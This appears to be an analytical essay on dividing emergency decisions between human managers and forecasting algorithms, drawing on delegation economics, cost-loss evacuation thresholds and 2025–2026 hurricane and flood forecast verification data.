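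Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the same estimate of 163 pounds and guessed again. Those told that the estimate came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those told that it came from other people. In another experiment, 66% of participants preferred to bet on an algorithm's forecast rather than their own.

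Logg's and Dietvorst's findings are more compatible than they seem. Logg's participants knew nothing about the algorithm's past mistakes, and the people in Dietvorst's studies who had not seen the model make mistakes also tended to choose it or were evenly split. People seem to become averse to an algorithm after they see it fail, and any emergency manager who has sat through a false alarm has seen such a failure.

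Experience may make people less willing to take advice. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors, against 301 members of the public. These professionals are the closest group to emergency managers in this research. They gave little weight to advice from any source, so confidence in their own judgement seems a likelier explanation than dislike of algorithms. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's, but this result rests on only three forecasts, about Tesla's deliveries, sanctions over cyber attacks and Brexit. In emergency work, a Danish trial found that alerts from a machine-learning model did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest.

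People will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, according to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020). Giving emergency managers a little control may therefore make them more willing to follow one. An agency could let them adjust a forecast by a few percentage points without giving a reason and ask for one only for larger changes.

An elected official also has to consider the public. *On Preferring People to Algorithms* reports a survey across several countries in which a strong majority preferred a human decision-maker. A short description of the data behind the algorithm cut that majority by 11 percentage points, and people with good experience of algorithms tended to prefer them. An official who follows software against a trusted manager's advice may therefore have to justify the decision to the public, even if the software was right.

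### What a good test can miss

Software often predicts a *proxy*, something easy to record that stands in for the harm people care about. If a county trains its damage-ranking software on insurance claims, the software will favour streets where people have insurance. If the county also uses claims to compare the software with its manager, the comparison won't reveal this fault, and a manager who sends crews to uninsured renters will score worse. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the general problem that the choice of a measure determines in advance which decisions count as best.

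Defenders can answer that managers use proxies too, such as the number of calls from a neighbourhood, and seldom write them down. People can inspect a written measure, argue about it and change it before the storm. That is a good reason to prefer a written measure, but it doesn't show that the measure is right. If the measure leaves out something the town cares about, like evacuating the care home first, a manager has good grounds to override the software, even if the software is accurate.

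An algorithm's track record can also go out of date. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years. The record can also stop being reliable when the software is moved to a new place. Gormley and colleagues note that "clammy" means a cold sweat in some parts of the United Kingdom and hot and sweaty in others, which matters for software that listens for signs of shock.

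Supporters of the default can reply that it should apply only where the test results still hold. An agency can test the software locally and regularly, but it also has to decide who declares that conditions have left the tested range. If the manager on duty decides, they can set the default aside whenever they dislike it. It is safer to set limits beforehand, such as the highest river level in the test, and suspend the default when conditions exceed them. But fixed limits will miss changes that nobody thought of, and the dredging might be one.

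Comparisons of human judgment with formulas may also understate people's skill. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, an academic's online notebook, contrasts these comparisons with research suggesting that people judge very well when they meet familiar problems in their usual form. A psychiatrist working from a file, or a manager working from a table of gauge readings, may therefore be at a disadvantage. This doubt is partly answered by the fact that a formula can use what people notice. Meehl expected clinicians to go on observing patients and recording what they saw, and a deputy on a bridge could likewise report the water level for the model to use.

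None of this helps with a recommendation that nobody can check against an outcome. Vardi and Sedoc (2026) argue in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* that much of the advice people now take from language models is of this kind. They propose testing how well a recommendation holds up when the question is repeated or changed. If a model advises clearing the east bank before the west, an agency could ask again, swap the order of the options, add details such as a flooded road, and then try a related situation. A recommendation that changes when the question is merely repeated or the options are reordered has no support. Across seven models, independent human judges tended to agree more with recommendations that passed more of these tests. But a model can give the same bad advice every time, so stability cannot replace a record of results. A manager who receives a drafted evacuation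 plan still has to check it line by line.

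## The case for dividing decision rights by type of decision

An evacuation order rests on an estimate of how likely a flood is and a judgment of how bad it would be compared with a needless evacuation. Defenders of the experienced manager and defenders of the tested algorithm both tend to give one side the whole decision. A third group, mostly economists, would have whichever has the better record, often the software, estimate the probability, and have a person who answers to the town decide how much risk to accept. A flood model may draw on far more floods than any manager has seen, but its data don't show how many nights in a school gym the town will tolerate.

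### Separating prediction from judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, treat recent AI as a cheap source of *prediction*, which means using known information to produce new information. They use *judgement* narrowly, to mean finding out what each action is worth in each situation that might arise. Most people would call a manager's hunch that the river won't flood a judgement based on experience, but these economists would class it as a prediction, and perhaps one that software could make more accurately.

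Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The decision would be easy if the bank knew whether the payment was genuine. When it is unsure, it also has to know how much it would lose by turning away an honest customer and by paying a thief. They then discuss a machine that reports a 33.3% chance that a mass in the liver is malignant. Somebody still has to judge whether a biopsy is worth doing, and the economists ask whether that should be the radiologist or someone later in the patient's care. A river forecaster is in a similar position, since skill with gauges brings no special knowledge of how an evacuation affects a family.

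Better prediction also changes which judgements are useful. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, compare a safe action with a risky one whose value depends on events. Suppose leaving is worth 60 to the river town either way, while staying is worth 100 if the river doesn't flood and nothing if it does. If both outcomes are equally likely, staying is worth 50 on average, so the town leaves. Only an unexpected advantage of staying could change that decision. For example, if staying let the hospital finish urgent operations, and this raised its value without a flood to 150, the average would rise to 75 and the town would stay.

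Now suppose a reliable forecast shows that the river will hold. The town plans to stay, so learning of another advantage of staying wouldn't change the decision, but learning of an unexpected drawback could. If the power company is about to cut off the district, staying may be worth only 50 even on a dry night, and people should leave. As forecasts improve, the manager's knowledge therefore matters most when it includes a hidden drawback of the riskier choice.

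Agrawal and colleagues also model a person who becomes worse at spotting hidden costs in any one situation as the number of situations to monitor grows. In this model, the best policy is to leave the less consequential situations to the machine, including some in which the person would have chosen better. An emergency manager working alone might let software decide when to text residents about a flooded underpass and focus on decisions about the levee.

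The model assumes that human judgement is accurate, though the economists acknowledge that people have biases. They also expect the boundary to move. Each time a manager intervenes because of a hidden cost, the software gains an example, and with enough of them it could predict the intervention. This happens more slowly for rare events because they supply few examples. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022), in *From prediction to transformation*, expect that decision rights "will flow to where judgment is still needed". In a county, that could shift influence from a coordinator whose main advantage was knowing the river to the elected judge.

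### Why authority can stay with the less accurate person

Accuracy is one reason to give someone a decision, and another is that authority affects how hard people work. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior and a subordinate who must choose one project from several. Neither knows at first which projects are good, and some are bad enough that an uninformed person would rather do nothing than guess. Each can put effort into finding out. Their aims overlap, but they may prefer different projects.

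In Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, a Texas county judge would be the superior and the emergency management coordinator the subordinate. If the judge has formal authority and learns the facts, they pick the plan they prefer. If the judge learns nothing, they do best to approve whatever the coordinator proposes, which gives the coordinator real authority. In a disaster, the superior normally has too much to oversee and decisions are urgent, and Aghion and Tirole found that each of these conditions makes such rubber-stamping more likely.

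The coordinator gains less from working to learn the facts if the judge can overrule the result. Let *E* be the probability that the judge learns the facts, and *b* the coordinator's benefit from the coordinator's favourite plan. The judge's favourite plan gives the coordinator only a fraction *β* of that benefit. If the judge makes the final decision, the coordinator's gain from learning the facts is (1 − *E*)*b*. If the coordinator makes it, the gain is (1 − *βE*)*b*, which is larger whenever *β* is below 1. With *E* at 40% and *β* at one half, giving the coordinator the final decision raises the gain from 0.6*b* to 0.8*b*, so the coordinator works harder.

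The judge gives up control to get this effort. Suppose the coordinator learns the facts 60% of the time when the judge can overrule and 80% of the time otherwise, and the judge's favourite plan is worth 100 to the judge. If the coordinator's favourite is worth 50 to the judge, keeping authority yields 58 on average and delegating yields 48. If it is worth 80, keeping authority yields 69 and delegating yields 72. Delegating is better for the judge when the two want similar things. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate whose aims differ widely from the superior's may withhold information for fear that the superior will use it to overrule them.

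Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans extend this reasoning to a choice between a person and an AI. They worry that people who rely on an AI system may "fall asleep at the wheel" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2020). In their model, an organisation gives the final decision to one or the other. The AI's choices fit the organisation's aims better, but the person can learn what the options are worth if they think it is worth the effort. An organisation that needs this effort may leave the decision with the person even when the AI performs better. It may also choose to invest less in making the AI reliable.

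In a hypothetical county, flood software is available on 90 nights out of 100 and right on 81 of them, while a manager who prepares carefully is right on 87 nights out of 100. If the software decides, the manager stops preparing and is right on only half of the ten nights when the software is down, so the county makes 86 good decisions. If the manager keeps the final word and keeps preparing, the county makes 87, even though the software is more accurate when it runs.

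The advantage is fragile. With five nights of failure instead of ten, letting the software decide would produce 88 good decisions to 87. If drills kept the manager just as well prepared as having the final word does, letting the software decide would produce nearly 90 good decisions even with ten nights of failure. So the argument holds only if authority is the best available way to keep the manager alert, and the three models contain no data on emergency managers that could settle this. Workplace research doesn't settle it either. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on technology and work and found only 14 with direct evidence on who holds decision authority.

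### The cost-loss rule

If software supplies a probability and an official supplies the values, the *cost-loss rule* can combine them. The rule goes back to the early twentieth century, according to *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European weather forecasting centre.

Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting would prevent and *p* the probability of the harmful event. Acting costs *C* whether or not the event happens. Waiting costs nothing if the event does not happen and *L* if it does, so its average cost is *pL*. Acting has the lower average cost when *C* < *pL*, so the decision threshold is *p* = *C*/*L*. For an evacuation, *L* includes the people and perhaps their cars, but not the houses, because evacuating would not save them.

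Suppose an evacuation costs 2 million and would prevent a loss of 20 million if a flood came. Evacuating is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above a threshold of 2/20, or 10%. The software puts the chance at 15%, and a veteran manager puts it at 5%. By the software's estimate, waiting costs 3 million on average, so the town should evacuate. By the manager's, waiting costs 1 million, so the town should stay. If darkness and wet roads raise the cost of evacuating to 4 million, the threshold becomes 20%, and the town should stay by either estimate.

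| | Software: 15% | Veteran manager: 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of waiting | 3 million | 1 million |
| Evacuation costs 2 million (threshold 10%) | Evacuate | Wait |
| Evacuation costs 4 million (threshold 20%) | Wait | Wait |

The two still disagree about the river, but the disagreement no longer affects the decision. It would do so only if the evacuation cost between 1 million and 3 million, which would put the threshold between their estimates. An agency can therefore save time by working out the threshold before debating the forecast.

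Averaging the two estimates gives 10%, exactly the threshold for evacuating. Giving the software slightly more weight means evacuating, and giving the veteran slightly more means waiting, so averaging turns the dispute over who decides into a dispute over weights. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes adjusting the AI's weight as evidence of its reliability accumulates, relying more on its validation history than on its reported confidence. In simulations, this policy beat five simpler ones except when the AI was persistently poor, in which case quickly returning to the established method worked better. Dixon also tested the policy on historical market data, which accumulate much faster than flood records.

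Averaging the two estimates can also be a mistake. If the veteran has already seen the software's 15% and lowered it because of last summer's dredging, averaging counts the software's forecast twice. Suppose instead that the two estimates rest on entirely separate evidence and that the river floods on 2% of such nights. Both estimates are then above the usual rate, so each is a reason for concern, and combining them by the rules of probability gives about 31%. Before merging two estimates, an agency needs to know what evidence each one already reflects.

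### What the sums leave out

An evacuation that proves unnecessary may make people less likely to obey the next order. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run up the hill, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each. Under this rule, the shepherd boy would be right to shout when the probability of a wolf reaches 10%, the same threshold as in the river town, even though as many as nine alarms in ten might be false.

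Roulston and Smith show that the best warning threshold stays the same if a fixed share of people ignore every warning, but rises if false alarms make people stop responding. Their simplest version assumes that all forecast probabilities are equally common and that the share of people who obey equals the threshold, so 60% of people obey warnings issued at 60%. The best threshold is then about 58% when acting costs very little compared with the loss. The same formula gives 59% for the river town's costs. The UK's National Severe Weather Warning Service used a 60% threshold for its early warnings at the time.

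That result weakens for extreme events, for which high forecast probabilities are rare. Roulston and Smith found that when the public is quite intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold to 60% cut average costs by less than 5%. They also note that researchers understand little about how false alarms affect obedience. Still, the chance that people will refuse to leave again after a false alarm is a legitimate reason for a manager to set a higher threshold. The manager should give that reason openly, because lowering the estimated chance of a flood instead would mislead everyone else who uses the figure.

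The example also leaves out deaths on the road. Suppose the county values a life at 10 million and sees a one-in-five chance that somebody will die during a night evacuation. That adds 2 million to the expected cost of evacuating and doubles the threshold to 20%. Any threshold for evacuating people implies a price on a life, though many officials dislike setting one.

Volcanologists have made this choice explicit. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* sets out evacuation thresholds for Auckland, New Zealand, which sits on a volcanic field. If a life is valued at NZ$4.46 million and the evacuation lasts one month, the threshold is about a 0.3% probability of volcanic impact. If a life is valued at NZ$1.8 million and the evacuation lasts three months, it is about 2%. The threshold differs about sevenfold even though the science is the same. The economists' main reason for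 separating the job of estimating the probability from that of setting the threshold is that a volcanologist has no special claim to choose between those values.

The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for a better forecast. Suppose the software's 15% forecast comes at 4 p.m., when an evacuation still costs 2 million, and a better forecast is due at 10 p.m. The later forecast has a one-in-four chance of putting the risk at 60%, and otherwise it will rule out a flood. If a night evacuation costs 4 million but still prevents the whole loss, waiting costs 1 million on average, half as much as evacuating at 4 p.m. But if half the loss has become unavoidable by 10 p.m., waiting costs 2.5 million on average, and evacuating at 4 p.m. is better. The manager may know better than the software how much of an evacuation the town can still complete after dark.

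### Turning the idea into a procedure

An agency can start by sorting its decisions by how much time is available, how hard they are to reverse and how much is at stake. The table shows one possible division for emergency managers.

| Decision | Time available | Cost of reversing it | Who decides | Use of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a crew out of a burning building | Seconds | Low | Incident commander, without having to give a reason | Alerts |
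| Sending an ambulance | A minute or so | Low, since more help can follow | Dispatcher, following a tested protocol by default | Ranking by urgency |
| Closing a road that floods | Up to an hour | Usually low | Duty officer, at an agreed water level | Automatic trigger |
| Evacuating a district | Hours | High | Elected official, advised by the emergency manager | Probability to set against an agreed threshold |

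Overriding the software may be riskier in one direction than in the other. A fire department could let an incident commander withdraw a crew against the software's advice at any time, but require a second officer's agreement to keep a crew inside after the software has warned of a collapse. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement called *contingent delegation*, in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can step in afterwards. Stepping in has serious drawbacks, so the superior overrules the subordinate only when letting the decision stand would be worse. A similar arrangement would suit road closures, which are easier to reverse. A duty officer could close a road at once, and the emergency manager could reopen it later.

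The next step is to agree on triggers before the season starts, when nobody is tired and no neighbourhood is in danger. Evacuation decisions often lack this preparation. In *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, Marzocchi and Woo (2007) observed that a few people usually decide "subjectively", with little quantitative support. They proposed combining eruption probabilities with a cost-benefit calculation, and Marzocchi and Woo (2009) developed the approach for Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei in Italy.

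*In Their Shoes* (Huang, van Werkhoven and DeBree, 2026) describes a training exercise for Hanalei, a small town on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, that gives an example of a staged plan. Participants were split into weather forecasters and emergency managers. The forecasters decided whether to issue a flash flood watch, advisory or warning. The managers' actions escalated with the danger. They were to close the bridge if there was a risk of death or serious injury at the crossing, prepare to evacuate if a threat to life was imminent, and evacuate if the threat was confirmed.

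The National Weather Service's alert level for the river at the highway bridge is 7.3 feet, a height that causes no damage but calls for attention. The managers' ladder has no such numbers, so managers could easily disagree about whether "imminent" or "confirmed" applies. Huang and colleagues intended some of this ambiguity because they wanted participants to experience unclear thresholds. An agency could remove much of it by attaching a river level or a probability to each step.

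Agencies also need rules for when a manager may override a trigger, and the three kinds of conflict in the river town suggest three grounds. The software may lack a checkable fact, such as the dredged channel. Conditions may have gone beyond the software's tested range. The software's measure may leave out an agreed aim, such as moving the care home first. Disliking the threshold would not be a ground, because the agency should have settled that argument before the season.

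The procedure should name one person and a deputy who may override, and set a time limit. If neither has acted within, say, 20 minutes, the agreed action goes ahead. Otherwise, checking the forecast can use up the time needed to evacuate. Aghion and Tirole's analysis of urgency supports adjusting the limit to the situation, since the best length for an investigation increases with the time available and decreases with trust in the proposal. A county with a day's warning has time for a longer discussion than one facing a flash flood.

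The last step is to record the reason, the probability the manager would have given, and the threshold then in force. New Zealand's June bill covers part of this by requiring Controllers to report which emergency powers they used and why. But a Controller who decides not to act on a forecast has used no power and so has nothing to report under that rule. An agency's own log should cover decisions to act and decisions not to act, or the agency won't be able to score the overrides later.

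### Events that do not stay in their category

Hanalei also shows how the sorting can fail. The highway over its bridge is the only road connecting the town to the rest of the island, so closing the bridge to protect drivers also stops residents from driving to safety. Yet the closure looks ideal to hand to a trigger, because staff can reopen the bridge within minutes. A duty officer following the ladder step by step could close it as a minor decision and rule out evacuating the town by road.

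Other events change category as they grow. A dispatcher can handle one call about chest pain by protocol, but forty calls about breathing trouble from the same street may mean a chemical leak, which is a matter for the emergency manager. Someone has to declare that the event has changed, and that person in effect decides who is in charge. The safest rule is probably to let anyone in the chain of command move a decision up, but only the person above move it back down. This will send some trivial matters to busy people, which is the overload that Aghion and Tirole warn about.

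Triggers can also depend on the wrong measurement. In the first Hanalei scenario, the 12-hour rain forecast for the town of Kapaa fell from 0.59 inches to 0.30 and then 0.08 over 21 hours, while the written forecast changed to near-certain thundershowers with heavy rain in the mountains. A trigger based on forecast inches would have been further from being met as the written forecast became more alarming. A trigger based on the river's height would avoid this problem, but in a small, steep basin like Hanalei's, the river rises with very little warning.

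People who write rules cannot foresee everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why economists expect contracts to have gaps: nobody can imagine every situation, and describing the foreseeable ones takes time and money. A promise to deliver peas next Tuesday seems complete until a hurricane destroys the crop. Courts and custom then fill the gap, but a duty officer cannot wait for a court. Someone therefore needs authority over cases the trigger does not cover, and in those cases the procedure again relies on that person's experience.

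Fixed triggers also waste some of the benefit of better forecasts. Agrawal and his co-authors argue that AI will require organisations to move from catch-all rules to customised decisions, according to The European's *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI*. One answer is to fix the method for setting the threshold and let the number vary. The river town could adopt 10% by day and 20% by night, for example, and publish the costs behind both figures. If the software has a built-in vendor threshold, the town will first have to find out what it is.

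Some researchers doubt that prediction and decision can be fully separated. Tran, Huan and colleagues argue in *Reimagining How Flood Warnings Can Inform Decision-Making and Community Actions* that forecasters should build decision aims and tolerance for uncertainty into the forecast itself. They note that most people who die in floods are travelling outdoors, yet few if any operational systems provide timely information for people on the move. Even a highly accurate forecast of a river's height at a gauge may not give people on the road the information they need. The emergency manager therefore has a role in prediction, telling forecasters which places, hours and depths matter, but can still leave the probabilities to them.

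An agency can check a trigger against past seasons using the cost-loss formula given by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body. The cost of a trigger is *C* for every hit and false alarm, plus *L* for every miss. Suppose the river has flooded four times on record. A 10% trigger would have caused ten evacuations and missed one flood, for a total cost of 40 million at the river town's prices. A 30% trigger would have caused four evacuations and missed two floods, for a total of 48 million. But with so few floods, a single one can change which trigger looks better. If the flood that only the 10% trigger caught had stopped just short of the levee, the 30% trigger would have cost 28 million, while the 10% trigger would still have cost 40 million.

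## Are algorithms or experienced forecasters more accurate in emergencies?

Giving the estimate to whoever has the better record requires enough past cases to compare, and four floods on one river are too few. Weather agencies have far more, and they keep their official forecasts and later check them against what the storm or river did. The best comparisons of people with algorithms in emergencies therefore concern hurricanes and floods. The people in these comparisons are professional forecasters, not emergency managers, incident commanders or dispatchers.

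Hurricane forecasters are well placed to learn from experience. They issue a new forecast every six hours and soon find out how accurate the last one was, which is close to the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought people need to develop trustworthy intuition. An emergency manager may see one hurricane in ten years. If specialists cannot predict a storm's path better than software, a manager is very unlikely to.

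### Hurricanes in 2025

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts a storm's track (the position of its centre) and intensity (its strongest winds) up to five days ahead. After each season, staff compare these forecasts with the *best track*, their own reconstruction of what each storm did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2025 season, the first in which the Center used AI models, and compares the accuracy of the official forecasts and Google DeepMind's model on the same storms at the same hours.

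Most large models finish running after the official forecast is due, so the Center shifts a model's previous run, which may be 12 hours old, to match the storm's current position. The comparison used only versions ready in time for the forecaster, so no model had the advantage of newer data.

The table shows the average errors, with the official forecast first and DeepMind's second. Track errors are in nautical miles and intensity errors in knots.

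| Hours ahead | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic intensity | Eastern Pacific intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 / 19.6 | 18.0 / 18.3 | 6.1 / 7.1 | 5.4 / 6.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 48 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 96 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
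| 120 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

DeepMind's model was better than the forecasters at predicting where storms would go. In the Atlantic, its track errors were 15–18% smaller than theirs from one day to three days ahead, though the lead disappeared after that. In the eastern Pacific, the two were about equally accurate for the first day and a half, but the model's error was 14% smaller at three days and 27% smaller at four. The 18% gap in the Atlantic is large, given that the Center's three-day error in 2025 was only 5% below its average for the previous five years, though Cangialosi and colleagues call the Atlantic difference slight.

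Forecasters predicted storm intensity about as accurately as the algorithm in the Atlantic, and in the eastern Pacific their errors were 7–21% smaller at every lead time.

These results come from few storms. The Atlantic comparison has 193 forecasts at 12 hours but only 59 at five days, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. Two or three storms can determine a season's five-day result, so the small Atlantic differences at four and five days mean little. The comparison also omits the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because DeepMind's model became available late.

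Storms are also harder to forecast in some years than in others, so the Center compares its error with that of a simple formula that uses only past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour. *Skill* is the percentage by which a forecast improves on the formula. At 48 hours in the Atlantic, the formula's average track error was 190.6 miles and the official forecast's was 53.4, so the skill was 72%. Official intensity errors were 40–50% above their five-year average from 60 hours onwards, but the formula's errors rose even more, and the forecasters' skill stayed near its record high.

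The most dangerous surprise for a coastal county is *rapid intensification*, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in a day. Cangialosi and colleagues measured how well the Center predicted it with the *critical success index*, which divides the number of correct predictions by the number of cases in which forecasters predicted rapid intensification or it occurred. If storms intensify rapidly ten times, and a forecaster predicts it eight times and is right six times, there are also four misses and two false alarms, so the index is 6/12, or 0.5. Among storms that intensified rapidly from 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts had a higher index in both oceans than the models available at the time. This is the best evidence in the report for human judgement, and it concerns the cases in which mistakes do the most harm.

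Whether an agency should trust an algorithm over the Center's forecasters also depends on which algorithm it uses. The forecasters have long had *consensus aids*, programs that combine several models. One of them, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts were about as skilful as the best consensus aids, much as Meehl would have predicted. The US government's main global weather model did much worse in 2025, with an average five-day error of 362 miles, compared with 169 for the official forecast.

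### The 2026 season

DeepMind's model continued to lead on track in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports errors up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, the model had smaller track errors than any other publicly available model, and its five-day error was up to 30% below the official forecast's. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the forecasters', and HCCA's were the most accurate.

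Most of the evidence for 2026 comes from the Pacific. The Atlantic had only 10 named storms and one hurricane, while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026). Franklin's figures end a month before Isaias, the Atlantic's one hurricane. Dan Brown of the Center told The Straits Times that AI models performed "quite well for track" during Isaias. DeepMind's model had shown a possible storm a week before Isaias formed.

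Other AI models have been less reliable. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple average of past storms, according to Local 10. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on the previous year's storms. At that point the correction applied only to the model's single forecast, not to its ensemble, the set of many forecasts that professional forecasters prefer.

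Average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one update to the next. When Hurricane Lowell passed close to Kauai in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but its predictions swung back and forth before settling on a shift to the east, while the official track moved east gradually. Franklin thought the Center had found the right track sooner and with steadier timing.

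Steady forecasts matter to an emergency manager who has to book buses. Suppose a county starts evacuating when the forecast puts a storm within 50 miles, and the storm passes 60 miles away. One set of forecasts puts it at 45, 70, 48 and then 65 miles, with an average error of 10.5 miles. Another puts it at 80, 75, 70 and then 65 miles, with an average error of 12.5 miles. The first set is more accurate, but a county that followed it would start and cancel an evacuation twice.

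The Center accepts some loss of accuracy for consistency, according to Local 10, so part of its deficit in track accuracy may be deliberate. But consistency isn't much of a reason to have a person make the forecasts, because a program could steady them by averaging each run of a model with the previous two. Any method that waits for confirmation, human or automatic, will also be late to reflect a real shift.

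### Who forecast Hurricane Melissa?

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica at Category 5 on 28 October 2025, can be used as evidence for either algorithms or forecasters. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) describes the National Hurricane Center's performance as exceptional. Four days before landfall, the Center's track forecast was off by about 11 nautical miles. Almost three days before landfall, when Melissa was still a Category 1 hurricane, the Center predicted that it would hit Jamaica at Category 5. The Center had never before predicted Category 5 for a storm that was so weak at the time. Its intensity forecasts were more accurate than every model's at nearly every lead time.

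Software also deserves some of the credit. In the same preview, Cangialosi and colleagues write that better regional hurricane models and new AI ensembles had made forecasters more confident about issuing aggressive intensity forecasts, citing Melissa as an example. They single out DeepMind's model as very useful. The forecasters may therefore have beaten the models on Melissa partly because the models' output had led them to take the danger seriously.

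Hurricane Erick somewhat supports this reading. In June 2025, before the Center had DeepMind's model, forecasters underestimated how quickly Erick would strengthen before it reached southern Mexico. By October they had the model and got Melissa right. But these are two storms in different oceans, and other tools had improved too. The published scores can't settle the matter, because the Center issues one official forecast at a time and its specialists have already looked at the models.

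This problem now affects every comparison of the Center with AI. In 2025 the official forecasts beat HCCA by 6–7% on Atlantic storm tracks two and three days ahead, but this may not show that human judgement is better than a formula. The forecasters could consult DeepMind's model, which the Center did not add to any consensus aid until 2026, according to The Straits Times. Their advantage may simply have come from seeing a better model. Now that some consensus aids include it too, the contributions of judgement and formula are even harder to separate. The AI models aren't independent either, since, as Brown pointed out, they were trained on a baseline that physics-based models built.

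When forecasters who have seen the model's output beat the model, as they did on intensity, that output may have helped them. When they do worse, as they did on track, they would have done better by copying the model, at least when its output arrived in time, which was not always the case in 2025. The track results are therefore stronger evidence for the algorithm than the intensity results are for the forecasters.

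The Center could measure what specialists and AI models each contribute by having specialists on some shifts write down a forecast before opening the models, then revise it, and scoring both versions. It would publish only the revised forecast, so the public would lose nothing. The main drawback would be losing a few minutes of a three-hour forecasting cycle.

### Two flood studies that seem to disagree

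River forecasting allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can run a new model on past floods that forecasters handled without it. At the US National Weather Service's regional river forecast centres, a forecaster runs a physics-based model of the river basin, compares its output with gauge readings and adjusts it. This forecaster is *in the loop* because they shape every forecast. Someone *over the loop* supervises automatic forecasts and steps in only when needed.

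*The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-learning models with the real forecasts of the California Nevada River Forecast Center. The science magazine Eos reports that the data covered 50 locations between 2012 and 2022, with forecasts from one to 96 hours ahead. Earlier studies had mostly compared machine learning with simplified models run on historical data, which probably made machine learning look better than it would in operation.

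The forecasters did better than the machine-learning models at predicting river flow and raising flood alerts, even though the test gave the models the weather that was actually observed, while the forecasters had worked from weather forecasts with known biases. Eos reports, however, that machine learning could do better at very short lead times, before its accuracy declined. Tran and colleagues attribute the result to the forecasters' expertise, which kept their forecasts reliable despite inaccurate rainfall predictions. They conclude that human expertise is irreplaceable in operational forecasting, but a study of one forecast centre and one group of models can't establish that.

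*Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting* (McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a University of Minnesota study, found nearly the opposite pattern. It compared the researchers' model with official Weather Service forecasts by human experts. The forecasters were more accurate for the first 12–18 hours, and the model was significantly better after that.

The most likely explanation is that the models were different. Ghosh, Sharma and colleagues (2024) describe Minnesota's hybrid model in *Hierarchically Disentangled Recurrent Network for Factorizing System Dynamics of Multi-scale Systems*. One part of the model estimates the present state of the river basin, such as how much snow is on the ground and how wet the soil is, from about six months of rainfall, temperature and river flow. It tracks changes at fast, medium and slow speeds, because a storm fills a stream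 within hours but snow that falls in December may not reach the river until April. The other part uses this estimate and the coming weather to forecast the river's flow for the next seven days.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the hybrid design at 14 river sites in the Weather Service's North Central region, mostly on data from 2012 to 2019. They used a score on which 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's average flow. A standard neural network given only rain and temperature averaged 0.62. Adding recent river readings raised this to 0.73, and the hybrid averaged 0.79. At one site the standard network scored 0.14 and the hybrid 0.64. The University of Minnesota's press release on the research, *AI model could revolutionize flood forecasting* (2026), says that traditional tools still outperform models that rely on machine learning alone.

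Differences in rainfall data cannot explain why the models did worse than the forecasters in California, because the models had the better data there. They might explain part of the Minnesota model's success. Ghosh and colleagues' tests appear to have used recorded weather for the seven days being forecast, which forecasters don't have when they make a forecast. If the comparison with human forecasters did the same, the model's advantage would have grown with lead time, because rain is harder to predict further ahead and only the forecasters had to predict it.

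The rivers also differ. The hybrid improved most on a simpler network in cold, dry basins, where little of the year's rain and snow reaches the river and using weather data from further back helps most. This design suits Upper Midwest rivers that swell with melting snow. California's worst floods often follow intense Pacific storms. The main uncertainty then is how much rain will fall and where, and a forecaster who distrusts the rainfall forecast can correct for it.

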